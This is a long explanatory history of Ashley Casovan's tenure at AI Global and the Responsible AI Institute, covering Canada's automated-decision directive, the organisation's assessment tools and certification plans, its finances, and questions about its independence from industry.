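# Ashley Casovan, AI Global and the Responsible AI Institute

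## AI Global's founding and Casovan's arrival, 2016 to 2019

AI Global was a small nonprofit in Austin, Texas, that built practical tools for designing and using artificial intelligence responsibly. It has been called the Responsible AI Institute since 2021. Ashley Casovan, a Canadian public servant who had led her government's policy on automated decisions, became its executive director in August 2019 and stayed for about four years. AI Global already had a board, corporate backers and a plan for a certification mark when she took over, and she led the work of turning it into the Institute.

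Most of the surviving evidence about the organisation's early years comes from its own press releases and website, which give conflicting accounts of who founded it and when.

### From principles to practice

Responsible AI means designing, building and using AI so that it treats people fairly, people can explain what it does, and someone is accountable for the results. AI Global wrote on its website in late 2020 that without responsible design and management, AI systems can be biased or insecure and can violate human rights, often unintentionally.

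By 2019 there were already many principles for AI. In May of that year the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, adopted five, under which AI should benefit people and the planet; respect human rights, democratic values and fairness; be transparent and explainable; be robust, secure and safe; and have people who are accountable for it. These are non-binding recommendations to governments and developers, and they are very general. A bank that accepts the principle of fairness still has to decide which groups of loan applicants to compare, how large a gap in approval rates to tolerate, what data to test on, and who has the authority to stop a launch. AI Global wanted to supply tools for putting principles into practice in this way.

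Someone also has to check the bank's answers, and it matters who does. In a self-assessment, the bank's own team evaluates the system, with no outside check. In certification, an independent body states that the system meets published requirements. In accreditation, a recognised body, usually a national one, confirms that the certifier and its scheme are competent and impartial. Without accreditation, a customer who sees a certification mark has only the certifier's own assurance that it and its scheme are competent and impartial.

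### Canada's Directive

Casovan came from one of the few places where officials had made such principles binding. According to BetaKit's *Director of data and digital for the Government of Canada leaves*, she had spent more than five years with the City of Edmonton and more than six with the federal government, where she led the Open Government Portal and work on data and open source architecture. Her last post there was Director of Data and Digital.

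In announcing her appointment, AI Global (2019) credited Casovan with leading the development of "the first national government AI policy". *Ashley Casovan*, a profile from the IAPP, the privacy professionals' association that later employed her, calls it the world's first such policy "for responsible AI". Canada had already launched a national AI research strategy in 2017, so the policy can only be a first as a set of binding rules for a government's own automated decisions. The official text names no drafters, so the credit to Casovan personally rests on biographies and announcements like these. Nothing contradicts that credit, and the dates fit, since the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision Making*, a page on a government wiki, lists a first draft from 2018, when she was in the federal service.

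The rules took effect on 1 April 2019, and departments had a year to comply. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2021) places duties on a department whenever it uses a system to make or recommend an "administrative decision" about a client, an official decision that affects someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. (The Treasury Board is the cabinet committee that oversees how the federal government runs itself.) Even simple rules-based software without AI counts if it assists or replaces an official's judgement.

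The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* gives examples of what the directive covers. The directive applies to a tool that recommends approving or denying a benefit and to one that filters job applicants' résumés. It does not apply to an email spam filter or to software that merely applies a statutory minimum age of 18. Systems still in testing and national security systems are exempt. The Canada Revenue Agency is also exempt because of the statute that governs it.

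Some duties apply to every system in scope. The department must consult its lawyers from the concept stage, have a process before launch for testing its data for unintended bias, and monitor outcomes afterwards. It must also tell clients how they can challenge a decision. If the department buys proprietary software, the government must keep the right to access and test it, and to let outside parties audit it. Other duties depend on how much harm the system could do, which departments assess with a questionnaire called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment.

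### How the questionnaire produces duties

The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment (Archived)*, from when the Directive was still a proposal, had around 57 questions. The current version, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, has 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation. The numbers below are from the May 2026 version, so they show the method but not the exact weights used in Casovan's time.

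The answers to the risk questions produce a raw impact score of up to 169 points. Questions about the project account for up to 22 points, the system for 17, the algorithm for 15, the type of decision for 8, the impact on people and the environment for 52, and the data for 55. Impact and data together make up more than three-fifths of the total, so a simple formula that decides who gets a benefit can score higher than a complex model used for a trivial decision.

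Departments earn points for mitigation measures, such as consulting affected groups or keeping an audit trail, on a separate scale with a maximum of 77. A department that earns at least 62 points, the first whole number above 80% of that maximum, may deduct 15% from its raw score. For example, a system with a raw score of 90, or 53% of the maximum raw score, is in Level III. With 62 mitigation points, its score drops to 76.5, or 45%, which puts it in Level II.

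The table lists the consequences of that step. Its score bands come from the current tool, and its duties come from the 2021 text of the Directive.

| Level | Share of maximum score | Likely effects of the decision | Staff training | Approval needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | Little or none; reversible and brief | None | None |
| II | 26–50% | Moderate; probably reversible and short-term | Documentation | None |
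| III | 51–75% | High; ongoing and hard to reverse | Documentation and courses | Deputy head (the department's top official) |
| IV | 76–100% | Very high; irreversible and perpetual | Documentation, recurring courses and proof of completion | Treasury Board |

Peer review, public notice and human involvement also vary with the level. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* requires peer review for every project at Level II or above. At Level II, one qualified expert is enough, and a university academic or a contractor may fill the role. At Level IV, the department must either use at least two experts or publish the system's specifications in a peer-reviewed journal. Since the amendments to the Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, departments must also publish the review or a plain-language summary of it.

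At Level I, the department does not have to tell clients that it uses an automated system, and the system may make decisions without direct human involvement. At Level IV, a human must make the final decision. The department must also give notice in plain language wherever it offers the service, and publish a description of how the system works, the results of any reviews and the data used to train it.

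The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* describes a real case, a system that helps manage the workload in employment insurance, the federal unemployment benefit. The system received a raw score of 30 and a mitigation score of 29, which was too low to earn the deduction, so its final score stayed at 30. That is about 18% of the current maximum, well within Level I. The department therefore had to publish the assessment, but it did not have to arrange a peer review, give notice, or complete a Gender-based Analysis Plus, the Canadian government's standard check on how a measure affects different groups of people.

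The questionnaire has legal force, but it is filled in by the department that wants the system. The official instructions tell a team that does not know an answer to pick the option with the lowest score, so not knowing an answer makes the system look safer. Requiring the highest score would have been more cautious. Peer review is supposed to catch mistakes, but a system whose builders have underestimated its risks may be placed in Level I, where there is no peer review. Publication provides some outside check, and the Secretariat oversees compliance. The Secretariat has also kept revising the questions and the scoring, and its staff call the assessment a work in progress, according to the World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground*.

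### Who founded AI Global, and when

AI Global's history probably begins with another Austin group, AI Austin. Local entrepreneurs and investors formed it with city officials and the University of Texas at Austin, as Angela Shah reported in *Austin Innovators Form Group to Promote Ethical Use of AI Tools*. Its leaders were Tom Meredith, a former chief financial officer of Dell; Manoj Saxena, who had run IBM's Watson business; and Michael Stewart, chief executive of the AI company Lucid. Kay Firth-Butterfield, a British barrister and former head of Lucid's ethics panel, was executive director. The group planned projects in healthcare, law, education and social justice, and it hoped to make Austin "the hub of the AI community".

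All four reappear at AI Global, where Meredith was chairman in 2018 and Saxena in 2019, while Stewart and Firth-Butterfield sat on the board. WFEB's biography *Dr. Kay Firth-Butterfield* describes AI-Austin as a nonprofit for "the responsible design, development and use of AI", and AI Global described its own purpose in almost the same words in 2018.

That makes it likely that AI Global grew out of AI-Austin, but no known statement from either group describes a merger, a change of name or a transfer of work. In late 2020, AI Global's website still described Firth-Butterfield as AI-Austin's executive director, which would be odd if AI-Austin had become AI Global years before. The biography may just have been out of date.

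The list of founders also changed over time. In June 2018, AI Global (2018) said its founding members included the insurer USAA, the Austin software company CognitiveScale, the Saxena Foundation and Lucid. Two months later, Shah listed Saxena and Stewart among the founders in *Austin Group Joins Other Tech Efforts to Promote Responsible AI Use*, along with the University of Texas at Austin, USAA and the World Economic Forum's head of AI, a post that Firth-Butterfield then held. The 2019 announcement named only the university, USAA and CognitiveScale. The Responsible AI Institute added the Saxena Foundation and the health insurer Anthem when it later named a new president.

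Anthem's addition is surprising because AI Global had introduced one of the insurer's executives as a new adviser in August 2019. The other differences could come from shortening a longer list, although Lucid drops out after 2018. The Institute has also called Saxena its founder, and TU Wien's profile *Kay Firth-Butterfield* describes her as a co-founder.

The 2019 announcement and the release about the new president both give 2017 as the founding date, while the Responsible AI Institute's *Frequently asked questions* gives 2016. A post by Saxena on the institute's website, online by May 2025, refers to founding it "eight years ago", which could mean either year. Cause IQ's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Institute*, a summary of the nonprofit's tax filings, gives 2019 as the year the present legal entity was formed.

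The organisation was active before that. Hypergiant, a technology company, announced a partnership in *New partnership will promote collaboration and best practices for AI development* (2018) with AI Global, which it called a 501(c)3, the American tax category for charities. Either an earlier legal entity held that status or Hypergiant used the label loosely. The most defensible dates are 2017 for the start of the initiative, because that is the earliest claim on record, and 2019 for the legal entity. The 2016 date might reflect the beginnings of AI-Austin, but that is a guess.

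### A marketplace, then a new director

In June 2018 AI Global launched its first big project, the AI Global Marketplace, which it described as an app store for AI. Banks, insurers, healthcare companies and online retailers would find more than 2,000 "AI assets" there, such as datasets and trained models, and contributors would earn money when others used their work. The project looked quite unlike Casovan's work in Ottawa. The marketplace ran on CAMEL, an open interface developed by CognitiveScale. Saxena also chaired that company, so the nonprofit's main product depended on technology from a founder's business.

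Matt Sanchez, CognitiveScale's founder and chief technology officer, told Shah that a standard way of defining AI skills would allow a standard way of testing whether they "exhibit fairness". But most of the launch announcement was about faster adoption by business.

AI Global announced Casovan's appointment on 28 August 2019, and Roth (2019) reported it the same day in *Ashley Casovan named executive director of Austin-based AI Global*, an article for the Canadian business publication The Logic. AI Global no longer mentioned the marketplace when describing itself. It listed three projects instead: an online library of resources, an assessment for teams building AI, and a certification mark for consumers. AI Global wrote that it "has been focused on" these, so the change of direction had begun before Casovan started.

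It also named six new advisers, five from large companies (Anthem, NBCUniversal, PwC, HSBC and Microsoft) and one from the University of Texas. None represented a consumer or civil rights group.

Saxena, by now chairman, said that Casovan's knowledge and her ability to bring people together would help "build the trusted AI tools we need". Casovan said that people were becoming aware of what AI could do for them and to them, but did not always know how to make the best use of it. She wanted to support AI Global's members and anyone else building or using AI, and to make it easier to "balance innovation and protection of the public". In Ottawa, departments had been obliged to fill in the questionnaire, but AI Global had no such power over companies and would have to persuade them.

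## The first tools, 2019 to 2021

AI Global had no legal power over companies, so it offered them free tools. It called itself a "Do Tank" in *Practical Tools for Responsible AI*, an overview of its toolkit. By 2021 it had produced a questionnaire for teams building AI systems, a map of good and bad uses of AI, and a draft guideline on independent review. It had also started an online library and was still preparing its certification mark.

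### One set of criteria, two uses

The questionnaire and the mark shared a set of assessment criteria, the Trust Index. Casovan described the arrangement in the Responsible AI Institute's 2021 slide deck, *Adopting Responsible AI in Practice*. Anyone could use an open-source version of the index, the Design Assistant, to assess their own system. Accredited auditors would license another version and use it to decide whether a system deserved the mark.

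A company could therefore work through the free questionnaire, fix the problems it found and then seek certification against criteria it already knew. This need not make certification too easy, since companies also know the accounting rules before an audit. An audit differs from a self-assessment because someone else examines the evidence. Ayling and Chapman (2021), in *Putting AI ethics to work*, describe auditors as gathering records of a process, evaluating them sceptically and comparing them with a standard, independently of the people who manage the process day to day.

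The criteria drew on existing work. AI Global mapped more than 90 standards, policies, white papers and frameworks, and it was "not interested in re-inventing any wheels", according to the deck. Harvard's Berkman Klein Center had similarly compared 35 important policies and sets of principles, and Nesta, a British innovation foundation, was tracking 256 tools for governing AI. Casovan argued that a single framework would give practitioners a common understanding. She also wanted the rules to vary with region and context, which would make a single framework harder to achieve.

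The Trust Index was not independent of industry, although AI Global called it "independent". In 2020 AI Global gave the insurer Anthem an award for helping develop the index and the certification mark, and an Anthem executive was an adviser to AI Global. Three of the five directors on AI Global's website in late 2020 also held posts at CognitiveScale. People who build and buy AI know things that outsiders do not, and industry experts help write many technical standards. Still, companies that might want the mark were helping decide what it would require.

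### How the Design Assistant worked

AI Global released the Design Assistant in 2020. AI4Society, a group at the University of Alberta, won another of that year's awards for redeveloping it, so there was probably an earlier version. AI Global intended the tool for the designers, developers and product owners building a system, and wanted them to use it early so that they could anticipate problems.

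They answered questions under the six dimensions listed in the Responsible AI Institute's *RAII's Informative Cheat Sheets*: organisation maturity, accountability, data, fairness, interpretability and robustness. Organisation maturity means how well prepared an organisation is to manage AI, and interpretability means whether people can understand how the system reaches its results. A robust system keeps working in unusual conditions.

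Casovan's deck has only five dimensions. It omits organisation maturity and uses longer names for some of the others, such as "Explainability and Interpretability". She may have left out organisation maturity because the planned mark was for individual AI systems, not whole organisations.

One fairness question mentions the system's domain and tasks, then asks whether the user ensured "an adequate working definition of 'fairness'" for designing AI systems.

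A developer who doesn't know that common definitions of fairness can conflict cannot tell whether the team's definition is adequate. Suppose that 80 out of 100 loan applicants from one group would repay, and 50 out of 100 from another. A bank with perfect foresight lends to exactly those 130 people. By one common definition this is fair, because everyone who would repay gets a loan, whichever group they belong to. But another common definition requires equal approval rates, and the bank has approved 80% of one group and 50% of the other. To equalise the rates, it would have to reject people who would repay or lend to people who would not.

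Feedback from users showed that they needed more context to understand what the Design Assistant was assessing. The Institute responded with "cheat sheets", short guides in the form of checklists, comparison charts or series of questions. A user stuck on the fairness question could follow a link to an overview of popular definitions. Another sheet covered independent review. Most of this information was already online, but the Institute thought it was buried in dense text.

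The cheat sheets made the question easier to understand, but users still had to judge what was "adequate". A team could finish its system, find a definition the system happened to satisfy, and answer yes.

It is less clear what users got back. AI Global said the tool would help them "future-proof" their systems, and the Institute later recommended it as preparation for certification, for which it built a separate assessment with 89 questions. Neither description explains how the tool scored answers, or whether teams received a score or report at all. In *Responsible AI in the Global Context*, Reuel, Connolly and colleagues (2024) cite the Design Assistant among earlier questionnaires and write that many of these have opaque methods, undefined terms and unclear scoring, but they do not specify which ones. Unlike a high score on Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a poor result on the Design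 Assistant imposed no legal duties.

### A cancer screening system and an insurer

Casovan's deck describes how two organisations used the Trust Index. One was a national medical laboratory with an automated system for colon cancer screening. The other was a regional insurance company that used software to sort claims before anyone settled them. The table summarises the changes that the deck credits to the Trust Index.

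| Dimension | Colon cancer screening | Claims triage |
|---|---|---|
| Accountability | Better governance for reviewing trade-offs; training for users before launch; continuing monitoring for unintended outcomes | Risk review of the existing process; activity logs for future audits; a contingency plan for outages |
| Bias and fairness | Monitoring for anomalies in predictions; a way to challenge a possibly wrong diagnosis | Simulations of different scenarios; attention to different users |
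| Data quality | Much better practices for collecting, using and distributing data | Checks of historical data for accuracy and bias; limits on bias testing, to reduce the collection of private information |
| Explainability and interpretability | Counterfactual analysis; heat maps and other visuals; clear consent | Information about the system stays private, but the owner could explain it in an audit |
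| Robustness | Attention to edge cases (rare or extreme inputs) | Attention to edge cases |

The laboratory's changes look useful. In counterfactual analysis, a team changes one input, such as a patient's age, and checks whether the result changes, to help show what the system relies on. The data work may have mattered more, because the laboratory had not previously tested its data for bias or accuracy. But the deck names neither organisation and gives no measurements, such as the number of cancers the system missed before and after the changes. It is also unclear whether these were real clients or illustrations. One entry classes delays for a particular ethnic group as a reputation issue, alongside financial losses from unnecessary laboratory time. That is an odd priority, because a late cancer diagnosis is first a medical problem for the patient.

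An outside assessor might have questioned two of the insurer's choices. One was to limit its testing for bias so that it could collect less private information. An insurer that does not know its claimants' ethnicity cannot easily find out whether its software delays one ethnic group's claims more than another's, though this insurer's simulations might have caught some problems of this kind.

The insurer also chose to keep information about how the system works private, for proprietary reasons. If the method were published, competitors could copy it and people making false claims could learn how to avoid scrutiny. Explaining the system to an auditor in confidence is a reasonable compromise, but claimants, who have the most at stake, would not learn why the software had sent their claims to the back of the queue. Canada's Directive included requirements to explain decisions. The deck lists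 the insurer's decision among the improvements it attributes to the Trust Index, although it is hard to see what improved.

A self-assessment could still have done some good, because somebody at the insurer had to think about explanation, make a decision and write it down, which might not have happened otherwise. But the people who gave the answer also decided whether it was good enough. The insurer was willing to explain itself to an auditor "if required", but a self-assessment doesn't require that.

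### The library and the map

AI Global's community portal was an online library, much more modest than the marketplace of 2018. It held research reports, government policies, open datasets and tools, according to the profile of Colin L Phillips, AI Global's technical product manager, on Product Hunt, a website where people promote new products. Users could filter it by organisation, type of resource and their own role. A beta version came out on 1 February 2021. In a slide deck from the same year, Casovan described the portal as "under construction" and linked directly to some of the documents instead.

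Martha Czernuszenko led work on the "Where in the World is AI?" map, which AI Global announced on 30 October 2020. It soon had more than 300 cases of helpful and harmful AI, which users could filter by year and by field, from health services to law enforcement. The harmful cases included the algorithm that downgraded 40% of A-level (school-leaving) results in England and the wrongful larceny charge against Michael Oliver, a man in Michigan, after a facial recognition error. The helpful cases included a system that detected COVID-19 in people without symptoms.

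The team made the map because it had found from Google search data that interest in responsible AI peaked only during major news stories. The cases came from sources such as Awful AI, a list of worrying uses of AI, and AI Global updated them weekly, according to Civic Tech Field Guide's *Where in the World is AI?* (2022). A collection like this is good for starting discussions, and AI Global's working groups used it that way. It cannot be used to measure how common harm is, because ordinary systems that work tolerably well do not make the news. AI Global admitted that many cases fell into a grey area, that people from different cultures might label them differently, and that it was still discussing who should decide.

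### A guideline on independent review

On 28 September 2020, AI Global published a draft guideline, *Independent Review Guidelines for Responsible AI* (2020), and invited comments until the end of October. It chose this subject first because frameworks for responsible AI often recommend independent review without explaining how to do it.

A working group met weekly for several months, interviewed academics, clinical researchers and technology experts, and took bioethics as its model. In medical research, a committee reviews experiments on people and is supposed to put participants' rights above the potential benefits. The group thought AI companies were in effect experimenting on the public with little accountability.

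AI Global preferred that companies hire an outside committee for ethics reviews, much as they hire auditors to check their books, because financial incentives might prevent an impartial review in-house. This "ethics-as-a-service" hardly existed yet, so the guideline recommended hiring such a body "when such becomes available". A company that could not find or afford one could set up an internal committee, strictly separated from the sales teams and the rest of the organisation. Either way, a senior executive such as a chief ethics officer would be responsible for the review, in a chain of accountability separate from the chief executive and the finance chief. AI Global also wanted community advocates to take part, so that reviewers would hear from people the technology might harm.

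The internal committee has some precedent in medicine, where many research ethics committees belong to the hospital or university running the study. But researchers usually cannot begin without the committee's approval, and in many countries the law requires it. A company that followed AI Global's guideline would choose and pay its own reviewers, and would remain free to ignore them.

AI Global acknowledged this in the guideline, writing that "industry self-governance has historically proven insufficient" to ensure respect for human rights and calling on governments to regulate, even though its own main tool was a voluntary self-assessment. This is consistent if the tools were a stopgap until regulation arrived, or a way to help companies prepare for it, but it means AI Global did not expect voluntary measures to be enough. The guideline was still a draft when Casovan listed it in her deck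 in 2021.

### Did anyone use the tools, and did they work?

Some people must have used the Design Assistant, since their feedback led to the cheat sheets, but AI Global does not appear to have published any usage figures. The deck reports 80 responses to a survey, in which 22 organisations wanted to have products certified and 24 wanted to become certification partners. Those responses show interest in the planned mark, but not how many people used the questionnaire. The map had two followers on its Product Hunt promotional page, *Where in the World is AI?* (2020), which is a low number but a poor guide to how many people opened the map.

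There is also no known independent evaluation of the Design Assistant, which Reuel and colleagues mention but did not test. The EU's High-Level Expert Group on AI piloted a comparable questionnaire, the *Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI) for self-assessment* (2020), with more than 350 stakeholders before publishing the final version that July. AI Global discovered after release that users needed more help, and a pilot of that size is a good way to find confusing questions earlier.

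Most of AI Global's competitors also had little evidence that their tools worked. Kuehnert, Kim and colleagues (2025) reviewed 226 responsible AI tools in *The "Who", "What", and "How" of Responsible AI Governance* and found that the creators of only 82 (36%) presented any evidence of having checked whether their tool was usable or effective. Even a hypothetical case study counted as evidence, so Casovan's two examples might have counted too. Kuehnert and colleagues warn that people may misuse untested tools and be falsely reassured by them.

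Even when researchers do test a tool, they tend to ask whether people can use it, not whether it works. In *A Scoping Study of Evaluation Practices for Responsible AI Tools*, Berman, Goyal and Madaio (2024) examined 37 publications about 27 tools, and only four of the publications directly discussed whether a tool was effective. They had tried to pick widely adopted tools, yet found no evidence that seven of them had been used. The Design Assistant's cheat sheets were a sensible response to a usability problem, but a tool can be easy to use and still change nothing. Evaluators often watch one person try a tool alone, but at work, a developer who finds a fairness problem still has to persuade a manager to delay the launch.

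Testing whether the Design Assistant was effective would have meant comparing teams that used it with similar teams that did not, and looking at what each changed in its system. That would have been expensive for a small nonprofit and would have required companies willing to give researchers access.

The Design Assistant addressed some things that other tools neglect. *A Critical Analysis of Trustworthy AI Tools, Mark Frameworks* (Papademas, Ziouvelou and colleagues, 2026) analysed the OECD's catalogue, which had 938 tools in July 2025. Relatively few dealt with explainability, which was one of AI Global's dimensions from the start. Only 24 were trust or quality marks, and those concentrated on testing and operation, when bad data or a bad design may already be expensive to fix. A questionnaire for the design stage therefore makes sense, if teams answer it honestly and act on the answers.

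Whether companies do act is doubtful. Reuel and colleagues surveyed executives at 1,000 organisations with annual revenue of about $500 million or more. They scored 9% at the highest level for policies and governance, but only 0.8% at that level for measures that reduce risks in actual AI systems. The executives were reporting on their own companies, so the real figures may well be lower.

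## The new name, the members and the partners, 2021

AI Global renamed itself the Responsible AI Institute in 2021, partly because two of its tools, the Responsible AI Portal and the Responsible AI Design Assistant, already had "Responsible AI" in their names. Casovan wrote in the institute's blog post *What's in a Name?* that the organisation could now "catch up to our products".

AI Global announced its new name, the Responsible AI Institute, at George Washington University's bicentennial event, where it also launched a beta version of its certification. According to the press release, *AI Global Launches Responsible AI Certification Beta, Announces Rebranding*, the beta came out of more than two years of work with over 200 experts. The exact day of the announcement is uncertain. The organisation still used its old name on 29 December 2020, and Casovan was presenting under the new one by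 June 2021, although the institute's slides from that month still ended with an invitation to learn more about AI Global.

The organisation chose the word "Institute" to reflect the range of its members, who came from government, companies, nonprofits and universities, and to present itself as an institution that could guide all of them. Its new logo was an equals sign that also stood for guardrails, in black and white to signify "independence and clarity".

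The blog post also called the certification "the world's first independent, accredited AI certification mark", but it was not accredited. A year later, the Institute wrote in its white paper *The Responsible AI Certification Program* (2022) that Canada's accreditation body was still reviewing its first scheme. By then the Institute claimed only to be developing "one of the world's first" such programmes.

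### The old and new missions

In late 2020, AI Global stated on its website that its mission was to reduce the harm and unintended consequences of technology by building practical tools for individuals and teams. After the renaming, the Institute described itself as developing governance tools that "accelerate the design, development and use of Responsible AI".

The new name did not cause this apparent move from preventing harm to promoting adoption. AI Global had described itself in almost the same words in December 2020, and its 2018 marketplace was also meant to speed up adoption. The Institute did not change the mission on its tax returns, which in the year to August 2024 was still to guide the responsible use of AI for the benefit of "humankind and the environment."

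The bigger change was that certification became more important. AI Global had listed its planned certification mark as one tool among several. The World Economic Forum's *RAI*, a short profile of the renamed organisation, presents a "first-of-its-kind certification system" as the way the Institute helps practitioners. A certifier has to be willing to fail companies, so its ties to them matter more than those of a group that gives away a questionnaire. This made it more important to know who paid the Institute and who ran it.

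### What members paid for

AI Global called itself a "member-driven organization" that relied on its members' support. It promised them help navigating the many documents and tools on responsible AI, and direct contact with experts. Anyone could use the Design Assistant without joining, so corporate members were presumably paying for advice, contacts and a say in the certification. They gave expertise as well as money. Anthem called itself a charter member and took part in the certification pilot.

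The Responsible AI Institute's tiers and fees in 2021, if it had fixed ones, are unknown. By April 2025 it had three main corporate tiers, Advocate, Steward and Leader, according to its *Join Visionary Leaders in Shaping the Future of Responsible AI*. All three included guidebooks, quarterly updates on regulation and an assessment with a report on the gaps it found. Stewards could also appear on the Institute's podcast and executive panels. Leaders could publish jointly with the Institute and sublicense one of its assessments to others.

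Members at every tier could put the Institute's logo on their websites and marketing materials. This is a common membership benefit, but it is awkward for an organisation that also wants to run a certification mark. A customer who sees the logo might think that someone has checked the company's AI, even if the company has only paid a membership fee.

In 2026 individuals can join the Responsible AI Institute for free, according to its *Individual Membership*. For companies, the Institute's *Build AI governance with independent support* adds a Partner tier, whose members can license some of the Institute's frameworks and use them with their own clients. Neither the 2025 nor the 2026 offer gives a price for companies.

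### What the tax returns show

American charities file a public annual tax return, Form 990. Siviq, a website that republishes data from these returns, has detailed figures for the Institute for the years ending in August 2022, 2023 and 2024. Neither Siviq nor Cause IQ's list of filings includes the return for the year of the renaming, September 2020 to August 2021. Some of its figures are still available because the next year's return repeats them.

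| Year to August | Total income | Membership dues | Service contracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $207,834 | Not shown separately | None shown |
| 2021 | $614,110 | Probably $178,633 | None shown |
| 2022 | $1,163,338 | $325,350 (28%) | $836,623 (72%) |
| 2023 | $1,137,119 | $911,570 (80%) | $133,471 (12%) |
| 2024 | $1,743,850 | $1,548,984 (89%) | $112,042 (6%) |

The 2021 dues are inferred from the 2022 return, where a multi-year schedule lists the $178,633 on the same line as the 2022 dues.

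Income nearly tripled in the year of the renaming and almost doubled the next year. The 2021 total included $55,000 from "disqualified persons", a tax term that covers a charity's insiders and major donors, but their names are not in the surviving figures. Cause IQ's records include a $10,958 grant from the Saxena Foundation, added in September 2021, and an undated $90,000 grant from the Ayco Charitable Foundation.

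In the year to August 2022, most of the Institute's money came from service contracts. Form 990 does not require a charity to name its clients, so the return does not show whether companies in the certification pilot were paying for the Institute's help. Donations other than dues came to $1,365.

The Institute was still very small, with six employees that year. It spent $551,663 on contract labour for its programmes. Casovan worked as a contractor from Ottawa and received $250,909. Spending exceeded income by $178,598, which left net assets of only $11,102, so losing even one large member would have strained the Institute's finances.

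The charity wanted companies to submit to independent audits, but no independent accountant had audited its own accounts, according to the same return. This is not unusual for a small charity.

According to Siviq's figures, dues provided almost nine-tenths of the institute's income by 2024. Dues are steadier than one-off contracts, but many of the organisations paying them built, bought or sold AI.

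### Companies and universities

The Institute's press release lists the organisations with which it "collaboratively designed and piloted" the certification, but does not specify which of them helped write the criteria, which tried them on a real system and which only attended meetings. It also quotes four supporters, including IBM, which is not on the list of pilot partners. The table combines information from the release and the Institute's other documents.

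| Partner | Named in the pilot | Other known role | Quoted in support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthem | Yes | Advised AI Global; helped develop the Trust Index and the mark | Yes |
| American Express | Yes | An employee co-chaired the lending and collections working group by 2022 | No |
| EY | Yes | An executive joined the advisory board | Yes |
| Deloitte | Yes | None known | No |
| CognitiveScale | Yes | A founding member; three of its leaders were directors of AI Global | No |
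| IBM | No | Its chief AI officer advised the board | Yes |
| University of Alberta | Yes | A group there redeveloped the Design Assistant | No |
| University of Texas | Yes | An early backer; one of its professors was a director | No |
| New York University's Center for Responsible AI | Yes | A researcher from the university contributed to the Institute's approach | No |
| Queen's, Montréal and Oxford Brookes universities | Yes | None known | No |

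The list also includes BEACON, the Data Nutrition Project and the engineering association IEEE.

Anthem has the best-documented role. Rajeev Ronanki, its chief digital officer, said the company was contributing "insights and expertise" by taking part in the pilot. Deloitte probably had a role too, but there is no known account of what it did.

IBM's support consisted of advice and endorsement. Seth Dobrin, the company's chief AI officer, said that failing to put responsible AI into practice was "a threat to the bottom line". Dobrin later moved to the Institute, which listed him as executive director in its return for the year to August 2024.

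None of the companies appears to have published results from the pilot, such as which systems it covered, how they scored or what changed afterwards. Their involvement shows that large companies thought the project was worth some staff time, but it is weak evidence that the criteria worked.

### The certification partnership

AI Global worked on the certification with the World Economic Forum and the Schwartz Reisman Institute, a research centre at the University of Toronto that studies technology and society. On 1 December 2020, the three organisations launched a working group to develop a globally recognised certification programme for AI and automated decision systems (AI Global, *Independent Certification Working Group Launched for Advancing Ethical and Responsible AI*, 2020).

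They planned to bring together companies, policymakers and civil society, according to the University of Toronto's *U of T's Schwartz Reisman Institute and AI Global*. In the Schwartz Reisman Institute's announcement, Casovan argued that "high-level, non-binding principles" were not enough for tools of such scale and complexity. But the certification would also be non-binding unless customers or regulators began to ask for it.

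The partnership produced the Certification Working Group's *Artificial Intelligence Certification* (2024). Its contributors included people connected to all three organisations, among them Casovan, two people from EY, and others from the telecoms company TELUS and the Oxford Internet Institute.

The Forum was a less independent partner than it may have seemed, though there was nothing improper about its ties to AI Global. Kay Firth-Butterfield represented the Forum in a photograph with the Toronto announcement, and AI Global's website listed her as a director at about the same time. AI Global also gave one of its 2020 awards to Mark Caine, who worked on AI at the Forum, for supporting the working group. A few months later, Caine supplied the first endorsement in the release announcing the new name, praising a project he had helped to build.

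Casovan also contributed to AI Procurement in a Box, the Forum's guidance for governments on buying AI, which the Institute drew on for its own assessment.

### UNESCO and the Pentagon

AI Global's work for UNESCO was a single consultation. In March 2020 UNESCO set up a group of experts to draft a recommendation on the ethics of AI, and from June to August it collected comments on their first version, according to its *First Draft of the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2020). AI Global wrote that it had been asked to run one of these consultations, and published a summary on 31 August, a week before the date on UNESCO's revised draft. Finding out whether AI Global's participants changed anything would require comparing the two drafts with the summary. There is clearer evidence that UNESCO influenced the Institute, which wrote in its 2022 white paper that UNESCO's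 final text informed its own framework in areas such as data, gender and labour.

The Defense Department project was closer to Casovan's earlier work. In July 2021 the department's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, which helped the American military adopt AI, announced a pilot of a new procurement review process. The process was meant to ensure that the AI it acquired was in line with the department's ethical principles, as Helfrich (2021) reported in Military Embedded Systems. The Institute announced that it was supporting the pilot.

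This was promising because a military agency can refuse to sign a contract until the supplier provides evidence. Canada's Directive used the same leverage for software purchases.

It is unclear how much the Institute contributed. There is no known public evaluation of the pilot, and no count of the purchases it covered or the suppliers rejected under it. The Institute later wrote that it was building a certification for AI procurement on this pilot and its work with the Forum. In the 2022 white paper, it thanked Alka Patel, the Center's former head of AI ethics policy, among others. The two organisations were therefore in contact, but this does not mean the department had approved the Institute's mark.

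### How much demand was there?

In her June 2021 slides, Casovan reported 80 survey responses. They included 22 organisations that wanted certification, 24 that wanted to be certification partners, and 74 individuals and organisations interested in contributing time or resources. The responses came from North America, Europe, Asia and Africa, and from people in finance, technology, media, labour, regulation and government.

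More organisations wanted to help provide the certification than wanted to undergo it. This is slightly worrying for a new product, although 22 possible customers would have been plenty for a pilot. The slides do not show how AI Global found its respondents. If they were mostly people who already followed its work, they would have been more enthusiastic than the market as a whole. They could also say yes without committing any money, since the slides list no price. A better test would have been to ask companies for a deposit or a date by which they would submit a system.

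### Could the Institute be independent?

The board was the most obvious problem. In late 2020, three of AI Global's five directors were leaders of CognitiveScale, which sold AI software. Saxena was its executive chairman, Sanchez its chief technology officer and Joydeep Ghosh its chief scientific officer. A fourth director, Stewart, ran Lucid. Only the fifth, Firth-Butterfield, did not have a leading post at an AI company.

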